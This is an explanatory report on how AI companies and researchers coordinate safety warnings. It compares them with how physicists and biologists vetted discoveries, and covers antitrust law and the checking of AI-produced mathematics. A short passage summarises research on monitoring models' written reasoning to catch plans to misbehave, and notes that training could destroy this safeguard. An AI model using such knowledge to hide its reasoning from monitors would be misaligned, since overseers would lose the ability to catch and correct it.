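| Text | Main request | Who signed | What a signature doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, few from frontier AI companies | Which of the letter's many worries the signer shares |
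| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | How likely the signer thinks extinction is, or what to do about it |
| Reasoning-monitoring paper, July 2025 | Study and try to preserve people's ability to read models' reasoning | About 40 authors, including staff of rival companies | How long each author expects the ability to last |
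| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | More than 100,000 people, including politicians and celebrities | How a ban would work |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Build tools for slowing down | More than 1,300 company employees | Whether the signer wants to use the tools |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, organised the pause letter. Musk signed it and had funded the institute, and Huxiu describes the letter as his initiative. Huxiu also says that no key staff of leading companies took part, which is roughly right, though a few DeepMind researchers signed. The letter asked companies to make a sacrifice within weeks, which most people at the companies didn't want. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing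 down had not made much sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. The institute's early list also included fake signatures, including one for China's president, Xi Jinping, which helps explain why later organisers checked identities.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, got the heads of three frontier companies to sign by asking for much less. Its statement was a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It gave opponents few details to attack, but it committed nobody to anything, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve larger training runs.

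The superintelligence statement was nearly as short, but it called for a ban, and no chief executive of a frontier company signed it. Broad support among insiders seems to depend less on a statement's length than on what signers would have to give up.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, shows that researchers at rival companies can agree on specific recommendations. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to misbehave. The paper called this an imperfect safeguard that new training methods could destroy. It recommended that developers measure how readable the reasoning is and consider this when deciding how to train a model, which no company would lose much by agreeing to. The paper listed four expert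 endorsers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sutskever, separately from its authors.

A paper can also show where its authors are unsure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has 22 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark. They argue that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. They also discuss what might prevent this, such as a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, training runs that take months, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

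For the last of these, the argument depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It describes what happens after AI systems take over all AI research, when each improvement in software also enlarges the automated workforce. If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. In the simplest version of such a model, where extra researchers never get in one another's way, each doubling of software efficiency takes

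2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and with r = 1.9, about 28% less.

Chan and colleagues take those two values from a study of three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They call the evidence on r limited and the evidence on computing power mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow things down. Sceptical readers can therefore reject the forecast at a particular step, which they can't do with the three paragraphs of *Pacing the Frontier*.

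Their proposals are cautious too. They want policymakers to obtain more information about automated research inside companies, develop ways to constrain it and prepare society for rapid change. Under each heading they mostly list steps that governments "should consider", from standard reporting requirements to options for pausing specific work in data centres. That wording probably helped 22 people from such different institutions agree on one text, but readers can't tell from it how strongly each of them supports each step.

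Author lists also need careful reading, because the same person can appear under different affiliations. Dawn Song signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta and the paper as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ben Bariach appeared under Microsoft in July and under the University of Oxford in September. Both affiliations may be accurate in each case, but anyone who counts the companies listed on the paper will miss these two people's company ties.

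Companies can also sign under their own names. Willison recounts that four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft led a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 235 companies signed it. OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days afterwards.

For an important claim, a short statement and a long paper work best together, because the statement shows how many people agree and the paper shows why. Pachocki, Clark, Song and Bariach signed both 2026 texts, though different organisers produced them and neither was written to support the other.

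### What competition law allows

In legal terms, asking a government for help is also about the safest thing rival companies can do together. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. But under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, from two Supreme Court cases in the 1960s, competitors may still lobby jointly for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. They lose this protection if the petition is a sham, such as a baseless complaint meant to tie up a competitor. The doctrine also doesn't cover a private agreement among competitors to slow down while they wait for the government's answer.

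*Pacing the Frontier* stays well within these limits because individuals signed it, they addressed the US government, and no company promised to change its plans. The antitrust risk rose in September, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations within hours. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it.

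A lawsuit followed on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of a pact to slow development, but executives do not make an agreement merely by sharing a worry in public. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, describes proof of harm to consumers as the weakest part of the case because the alleged pact was so recent. That point is sensible, although an AI-written commentary carries little authority.

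Even so, AI companies should be careful about what they offer in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell a rival the terms on which it would end a price war. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A public offer such as "We will slow down if you do" is uncomfortably similar in form.

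Wording can also make a legal difference. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the AI companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and described delayed releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports this view and a more hopeful one from David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division. Lawrence argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output, and that the law permits restrictions that a legitimate collaboration needs.

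A joint safety standard can be illegal if it stops companies from doing more than it requires. According to Clubic, European carmakers cooperated on technology to clean exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agree on a common set of tests would therefore be wise to leave each company free to run stricter ones.

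| What rival companies or their staff do | Likely risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Employees sign a petition to the government | Very low |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for rules that would slow them all | Low, unless the request is a sham |
| Companies share technical details of an attack or a flaw | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Companies tell one another their training plans or release dates | High |
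| Companies agree among themselves to delay their next models | High, unless a court accepts the delay as a necessary part of a legitimate safety project |

American officials have been sceptical of an exemption. AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called it 'moat-digging' because he suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, instead promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

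According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Woodward pointed to a 2014 cybersecurity policy under which companies may share technical information about threats but should keep prices, costs, customers, output and strategic plans to themselves. That policy fits a warning about a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether companies may discuss the pace of development. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, which seems a better first step than asking for a general exemption.

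General guidance is scarce. The U.S. antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They collected public comments until May 2026 but had not replaced the guidelines when aicentral published *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

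Until somebody answers that question, competitors who draft a joint petition to the government can discuss all of its wording, preferably with a lawyer present, but they should not discuss when their companies plan to release their next models.

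## How do other sciences clear a discovery or a warning before announcing it?

Before a group announces a discovery or a new danger, it must agree on the wording, as the signers of a petition do, and also decide whether its evidence is good enough. Sometimes it has to decide while rumours are already spreading. Physicists and biologists have faced this decision several times, and some have described in detail how they made it.

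### A rehearsal with a false signal

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with two detectors about 3,000 km apart in the United States, and works closely with Virgo, a detector in Italy. In 2009 the two teams authorised about five of their members to secretly add false signals to the data by gently nudging the detectors' mirrors. Everyone else knew this might happen and promised not to look at the records that would reveal it.

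LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein give the reasons in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. Researchers on some earlier experiments had overstated their claims, and a possible discovery is a bad time to invent a procedure for confirming it, because emotions are high and reputations are at stake.

On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors, and the teams spent six months examining it. Physicists estimate how often noise alone could produce such a match by shifting one detector's record in time, so that no real wave can line up in both records, and counting the matches that remain. Fairhurst (2012) reported in *The Big Dog “GW event”!* that noise would produce a match this strong less than once in 7,000 years.

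The members still disagreed about what to claim. Some wanted to write only "evidence", some wanted to wait for more signals, and others thought such caution was too weak. They settled on a title that began "Evidence for the Direct Detection". In March 2011, more than 300 members met in California, with about a hundred others online, and voted to submit the paper. After the vote, LIGO's director, Jay Marx, opened an envelope and told them the signal was fake.

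The reviewers were right to approve the signal, because their colleagues had made it look exactly like a real one. The exercise tested whether 700 sceptical scientists could ever agree that they had enough evidence, which Kanner and Weinstein say had not been clear before. It also showed a limit of the statistics, since the figure of one in 7,000 years was correct even though the signal didn't come from space.

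An AI company could copy this exercise. Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models fall short of its threshold for automating research, but nobody can tell from that record whether its reviewers would recognise a model that crossed it. The company could test them by secretly giving them results in which human researchers had done much of the work credited to the model, and see whether they reported that it had crossed the threshold. It would have to keep the test secret, because a leaked false alarm could move the share price of a listed company.

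### Five months between signal and announcement

The real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, a few days before LIGO's rebuilt detectors were due to begin their first official run. By then, LIGO's members had settled several questions that might otherwise have caused arguments.

| Date | What LIGO's members did |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | Approved a written detection procedure |
| About 9 September | Voted on which journal would get a discovery paper |
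| 14 September | Noticed the signal, looked for false ones and stopped maintenance work |
| 5 October | Saw the results of the full search |
| 22–23 October | Presented the case to all members and appointed a team to write the paper |
| 21 January 2016 | Submitted the paper |
| 11 February | Announced the discovery after peer review, as the journal published the paper |

According to LIGO Magazine's *First detection!* (2016), many LIGO members at first assumed the signal was another test. Mike Landry, who worked at the detector in Washington State, asked Jeff Kissel, a member of the secret injection team, about every kind of false signal Kissel could have added. Kissel answered no each time. Staff then checked who had used their badges to enter the experiment halls and who had logged in remotely. They also had to consider sabotage. Robert Schofield realised much later that he and a colleague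 had been prime suspects, because they had recently worked at both sites and left the Louisiana site less than 20 minutes before the signal.

An automatic quality check had rejected the signal within about 20 seconds because it found a disturbance in other data channels at the same moment. Those channels turned out to contain uncalibrated copies of the signal itself, and analysts removed the rejection within two and a half hours. A company that relies on automated monitors to screen its test results could make the same kind of error, and would need people to review the rejected cases.

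Six people coordinated the discovery paper and had the final say on editorial choices. They went through 13 versions and more than 570 numbered comments or groups of comments, and polled the members on three points, including the title and the use of the word "direct". The six don't recall any issue on which they failed to reach consensus. Kanner and Weinstein, however, remember a contentious argument about whether to wait for a second black hole merger. A probable merger on 12 October convinced nearly everyone, and a clear one followed in December, so new evidence seems to have ended a dispute that discussion alone might not have settled. The published title began with "Observation" instead of "Evidence".

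Secrecy only partly worked. Eleven days after the signal, the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who wasn't a member, tweeted a rumour of a detection, according to Physics Today. *How gravitational waves went from a whisper to a shout* (Garisto, 2016) describes a later leak in which somebody saw the paper on a printer, a physicist emailed a whole department, a tweet quoted the email, and a reporter wrote a story based on the tweet. The paper had 1,004 authors, and Physics World doubted that so many people could keep such a secret. But the details stayed private long enough for the members to check them and for referees to review the paper, which was the main purpose of the secrecy.

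Garisto, an editor at the journal, thinks waiting makes most sense for researchers who don't have to worry about competitors, and frontier AI companies always do. Anthropic released a newer model about four months after it began using Mythos Preview internally. A company can't spend five months on every model, as LIGO did on its discovery, but it can decide in advance who will check a result, who has the final say on the text and what would count as enough evidence. Setting that standard of evidence is much harder for AI. LIGO's members could calculate how often noise would look like a black hole merger, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how often a model that can't replace a researcher would look as if it could.

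### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

LIGO's members had recent reasons to be careful. In 2014, before submitting a paper, the team behind BICEP2, an experiment at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. According to National Geographic, the detection disappeared when others examined the data. In 2011, the physicists of the OPERA experiment had announced particles that seemed to travel faster than light.

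OPERA timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on a journey of 730 km from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under a mountain in Italy. They appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have done. The team estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and an error from its equipment and methods of 7.4, which gives

60.7 / √(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 6

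Random error has about a one in a billion chance of producing a result six times as large as the combined error. But the 7.4 nanoseconds covered only the faults the team had thought of. Suppose that, before the experiment, the chance of neutrinos moving faster than light was one in a million, and the chance of an unnoticed fault big enough to produce the same result was one in a hundred. After the result, a fault would still be 10,000 times as likely as a discovery. More data would make a fluke less likely but wouldn't change that ratio.

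OPERA's members argued about whether to publish and then voted. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that a majority backed a plan by the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, to put the paper online and present it at seminars immediately, then send it to a journal later. Members decided individually whether to sign the paper, and about ten senior members out of 170 people declined. They included Caren Hagner and Luca Stanco, the leaders of the Hamburg and Padua groups, who, along with others, wanted further checks that could have taken several months. Hagner thought too many colleagues were relying on outsiders to find any mistake, and warned, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

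CERN's press release of 23 September 2011, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, was cautious. In it, Ereditato said that months of checks had found no fault that could explain the result and that the team was inviting scrutiny. According to the release, only independent measurements could confirm or refute the result. The story still made headlines around the world.

In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out one possible error, but it could not rule out faults in the timing equipment, which was the same in both measurements. In December the team found that a signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer to pass along an optical fibre than in 2006, because of a faulty connection. The delay was about ten times the team's estimate for all errors of this type combined. Reich (2012) explains in *Embattled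 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that a clock running slightly fast had hidden part of the delay. By June 2012 four experiments in the same underground laboratory, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. Hagner and Stanco did put their names to the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011).

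In March 2012 the group leaders held a vote of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. The vote was 16 to 13 against them, according to Cold Facts (2012), short of the two thirds that the rules required, but both resigned. Stanco's main complaint was about language. *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* (Commissariat) reports him saying that many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear that the result was preliminary. Ereditato replied that it had been right to release an "uncomfortable" result and then look for what was wrong with it.

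Hagner had the better argument, because the fault lay in a connection that only the team could inspect, and the team found it within three months of the announcement. Ereditato could fairly answer that the publicity brought in other experiments and may have made people search harder. AI companies are in a worse position than OPERA, because outsiders can't inspect their internal tests and no rival laboratory can run its own measurement on an unreleased model.

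OPERA let dissenting members leave their names off the paper, an option AI companies rarely offer. Readers could have noticed the missing names, but only if they knew whom to look for. A company could let the employees who ran its tests sign the published results individually and state how many declined.

### Grading a claim instead of making it or withholding it

OPERA's members had to choose between announcing an astonishing result and keeping quiet. Astronomers who look for life on other planets have considered grading such claims. In *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021) proposed a seven-level Confidence of Life Detection scale as a starting point for discussion. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, told Inverse that researchers should ideally rate their own work on such a scale in every paper.

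AI researchers could adapt the levels to a capability claim, for example like this:

| Level | Evidence for life elsewhere | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A possible sign of life | A high score on a test |
| 2 | No contamination | No solutions online or in the training data |
| 3 | Life could produce this sign in that environment | The tasks resemble the real work |
| 4 | All known non-living sources are implausible there | No hidden human help, shortcuts or selection of the best attempts |
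| 5 | A second, independent sign | The same result on a test that outsiders designed |
| 6 | New observations rule out explanations that others proposed later | Outsiders with access to the model check later objections |
| 7 | Follow-up observations of behaviour that life there should show | The model does the predicted work in ordinary use |

Larkfield's claim about its model would start at level 1 because some of the test tasks had published solutions. If the company dropped those tasks, the success rate could fall from 55% to 47%, but the claim would rise to level 2. A scale like this would reward the company for publishing the lower, more reliable rate.

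Critics quoted on Wikipedia call the life-detection scale "inapt and easily abused" and doubt that it would do much about sensational stories. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, thought that scales help scientists talk to journalists, but that getting everyone to adopt the same one would be hard. Their committee also saw value in a set of five guiding questions. Questions may suit AI better than a scale, because a test can fail a level 2 check but pass one from level 5, and a single number would hide this.

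If companies graded themselves, abuse would be a serious problem because "level 4" sounds impressive to customers. An external reviewer such as METR should assign the grade. Except with machine-checked proofs, level 6 may also take so long that the company has replaced the model before anyone completes it.

The grade would also measure only how well the evidence supports a claim, not how much the claim matters. That is fine for good news but not for a serious warning. If a test suggests that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer should strengthen the safeguards while the evidence is still at level 1 or 2, and look for better evidence afterwards.

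### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that they might accidentally create new diseases, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, though nobody had yet demonstrated the danger. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson and David Baltimore. They wrote an open letter asking scientists to suspend such work until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

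The journal *Science* published the letter on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. The letter specified which event would end the moratorium, which probably helped. In the 2023 letter, signatories asked AI companies to pause for at least six months but didn't propose a meeting to decide what came next.

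The conference took place seven months later at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. According to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), about 150 people attended, mostly scientists from the United States, along with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk, while the most dangerous should wait. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

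The organisers didn't invite most of the people who would live with the consequences, such as laboratory technicians and residents of the surrounding towns. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The narrow agenda let participants agree within four days, but their agreement didn't settle the matter for people who weren't there. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium.

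Commercial interests were still small. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about it. Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was founded in 1976. If the scientists had written their letter two years later, it would probably have been much harder to get everyone to stop.

AI companies are past that point, because they have investors to satisfy and rivals who would gain from any delay. One advantage they have over the biologists of 1974 is that fewer people have to agree, since only a few companies can train a frontier model. Their employees could also avoid Asilomar's main omission by inviting people who don't build AI to help decide what the risks are.

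### Mirror life: a warning from people who had wanted to build it

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things use almost only one form of each. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, made entirely of reversed molecules, does not exist. If somebody built one, immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it.

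In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of these scientists had seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they concluded from their own analysis that it was dangerous. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, much as Coxon's resignation carried more weight because Coxon gave up shares.

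The analysis required knowledge that no single field had. Someone who makes mirror molecules doesn't necessarily know how immune cells detect bacteria, and an immunologist may not know how close chemists are to building a cell. So the group brought together synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists. This is a good way to avoid the failure Stasser and Titus found, in which groups neglect facts that only one member knows.

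The scientists who warned about mirror organisms published a short article in *Science* that a minister could read, alongside a 299-page technical report that let sceptical biologists check the argument in detail. They opposed creating self-reproducing mirror organisms but not research on mirror molecules, so colleagues who developed mirror-image drugs could support the warning without giving up their work.

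Publication started the public discussion. Several authors helped to plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025, where others could scrutinise the findings. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, published in Russian by KZ24, reports another conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026 and a warning that year from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. It also mentions a doubt from British government advisers, who noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Scientists can't yet settle that question because there is no mirror bacterium to test, and nobody should want them to make one for that purpose.

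The mirror-life researchers had time for all this, since they estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Mark Davis, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about the possibility now, "we can prevent that future completely." AI researchers who fear an intelligence explosion may have a few years or less. Their case is also harder to make, because much of the evidence on automated AI research is confidential and experts still disagree about where to draw a red line. The mirror-life researchers could rely mostly on published experiments and a clear definition of what nobody should build.

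The 22-author paper on automated AI research comes closest to the mirror-life report. Its authors could strengthen a joint warning by adding a technical report with unpublished company data, after outside reviewers had examined what each company left out. But an AI company that reached the same conclusion as the biologists would have to give up a product it was already building, while the biologists gave up a distant goal that earned nobody any money.

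## Who checks a claimed AI breakthrough before it is announced?

Mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line, and a computer can check any proof written in a suitable formal language. AI companies' announcements about mathematics are therefore a good test of how much outside checking can settle. Two of these announcements caused fierce arguments in 2025, though hardly anyone found a mistake in the mathematics.

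### An exam and a list of old problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its proofs. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's, using a scheme that the organisers don't publish. A DeepMind researcher objected that nobody could claim a medal without that scheme, since one lost point would have meant silver instead of gold.

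The companies also disagreed about when to publish. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and DeepMind waited two more days. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. OpenAI's staff replied that an organiser had asked them only to wait for the ceremony to end. A third company, Harmonic, released its model's five solutions on 28 July. It avoided the argument about graders because the solutions were written in Lean, so a computer could check them.

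In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, so OpenAI could have avoided the embarrassment by emailing him first.

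OpenAI handled its next big Erdős result much better. When its model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, outside mathematicians, including Bloom, examined and tidied up the proof and published their own paper alongside it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bloom wrote that people still played "a vital role" in digesting and improving the proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. These modest remarks are easier to believe than the original tweet, and they did not diminish the result.

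### What a proof checker can settle

A computer can check a proof if someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, with each step following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel tests every step and rejects the proof if one fails, no matter who wrote it or how many experts believe it. A reader has to trust the kernel, the basic axioms and the wording of the theorem, but not the thousands of lines of proof.

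A programmer can still state the theorem incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the programmer forgets to require positive numbers, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as a disproof of the altered statement. This mistake is easy to spot, but a similar one is harder to notice in a theorem about fluids or quantum fields, where the definitions alone can fill many pages.

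A formal proof can be correct even if the paper published with it gives a different argument. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work had begun only on 1 September. OpenAI published a paper and a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore still holds, but a mathematician who spends months on the paper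 may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

A proof checker also can't show who deserves credit. According to the Indian news channel Aaj Tak, two New York University mathematicians who had been working on the same problem worried that OpenAI had used their unpublished research, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders can't settle this from the proof, because it would look the same in Lean whether the idea was stolen or independent. An auditor with access to the model's training data and the company's logs might be able to.

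Aaj Tak also notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, had not recognised the solution. This is little evidence of whether the proof is correct, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, even if a computer can check the steps quickly.

Judging whether a result is new is difficult even when a company doesn't repeat OpenAI's mistake of October 2025. Scientific American reported that the key step in a proof by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The theorem can be new even if its proof combines known ideas, but OpenAI's first press release seemed to overlook the earlier work, so readers would have thought the model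 more original than it was.

### Rules for proofs that nobody understands

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the AI industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's page on its purpose and members. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

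Hairer wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". This exception matters because the group was advising OpenAI on results the public hadn't seen. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

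AGMAI asked the mathematical community for advice, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. It said "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, so percentages would have been useful.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Its other requests are for companies that do so anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it in the usual way, with peer review and talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, AGMAI wants the company to supply the information that readers would otherwise have to take on trust.

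| What a reader wants to know | Does Lean settle it? | What AGMAI asks the company to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem true? | Yes | A formal proof where possible, or a clear note of what is missing |
| Is it the theorem people care about? | No | A separate file with the statement, which a program compares with the one proved |
| Does the paper explain the same proof? | No | Data that links the text to the formal version |
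| Are the ideas new? | No | A literature search, with citations even for ideas the model found independently |
| How good is the model? | No | The prompts, time and estimated cost, and the number of comparable problems it failed |

The number of failures matters most for claims about AI progress. A model that solves 372 problems has a 74% success rate if it tried 500, but less than 4% if it tried 10,000. The proofs would be equally valid in both cases, but only the first record would justify saying that the model can usually solve problems of this kind. Checking a proof by machine confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because the company chose which proofs to show.

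On 6 October OpenAI released 722 preprints, grouped into 372 families of results. It later withdrew three, according to The Indian Express's *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. That is a low rate, but mathematicians have had little time to look for problems. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, suggested treating the collection like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, which others now have to make sense of.

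Others did not want to help make sense of the release. In a statement the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It pointed out that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's main request. This criticism is fair, and any outside adviser faces the same risk, because a company can mention its advisers in an announcement whether or not it follows their advice. AGMAI has no power to stop a release.

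According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, the mathematician Terence Tao worries that people will struggle to learn anything from the companies' rushed, obscure papers, even though many of the results are formalised and so can be taken as correct. The article also quotes the Yale mathematician Sam Raskin, who keeps hearing of leading mathematicians who take money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it. Raskin gives no names, so readers can't judge how common this is. Even so, the public should know who pays a mathematician who vouches for a company's result, much as it should know the interests of UN panel members.

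### From discovery to publication

In October and November, OpenAI and Anthropic used several different routes to release major results.

| Result | Who saw it before the public | How people or computers checked it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths, by an Anthropic model | Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams | Both specialists worked through the proof and improved it | 5 October |
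| Local smoothing, by OpenAI's models | OpenAI staff, with outside experts advising on the release | Lean, a day after the models found the proof | 26 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, by OpenAI's models | OpenAI staff, with outside experts advising on the release | Lean, for a slightly weaker version of the result | 26 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, by an Anthropic model | Anthropic staff | OpenAI's separate refutation reached the same conclusion | October |
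| VP versus VNP, by both companies' models | Staff at each company | Lean, for both proofs | 23 November |

The 3SUM result took the most traditional route. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that this takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and that no method could reduce the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found one that does. Two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, simplified and strengthened the model's proof and put their names to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which reduces the exponent to 1.9992. They thereby took responsibility for the argument, as AGMAI recommends for any proof that a person understands.

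They could also judge its importance, which is hard to guess from the number. For a list of a million entries, the saving is a factor of

1,000,000^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.01

or about 1%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. No programmer will notice. But theorists had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments fail however small the improvement is.

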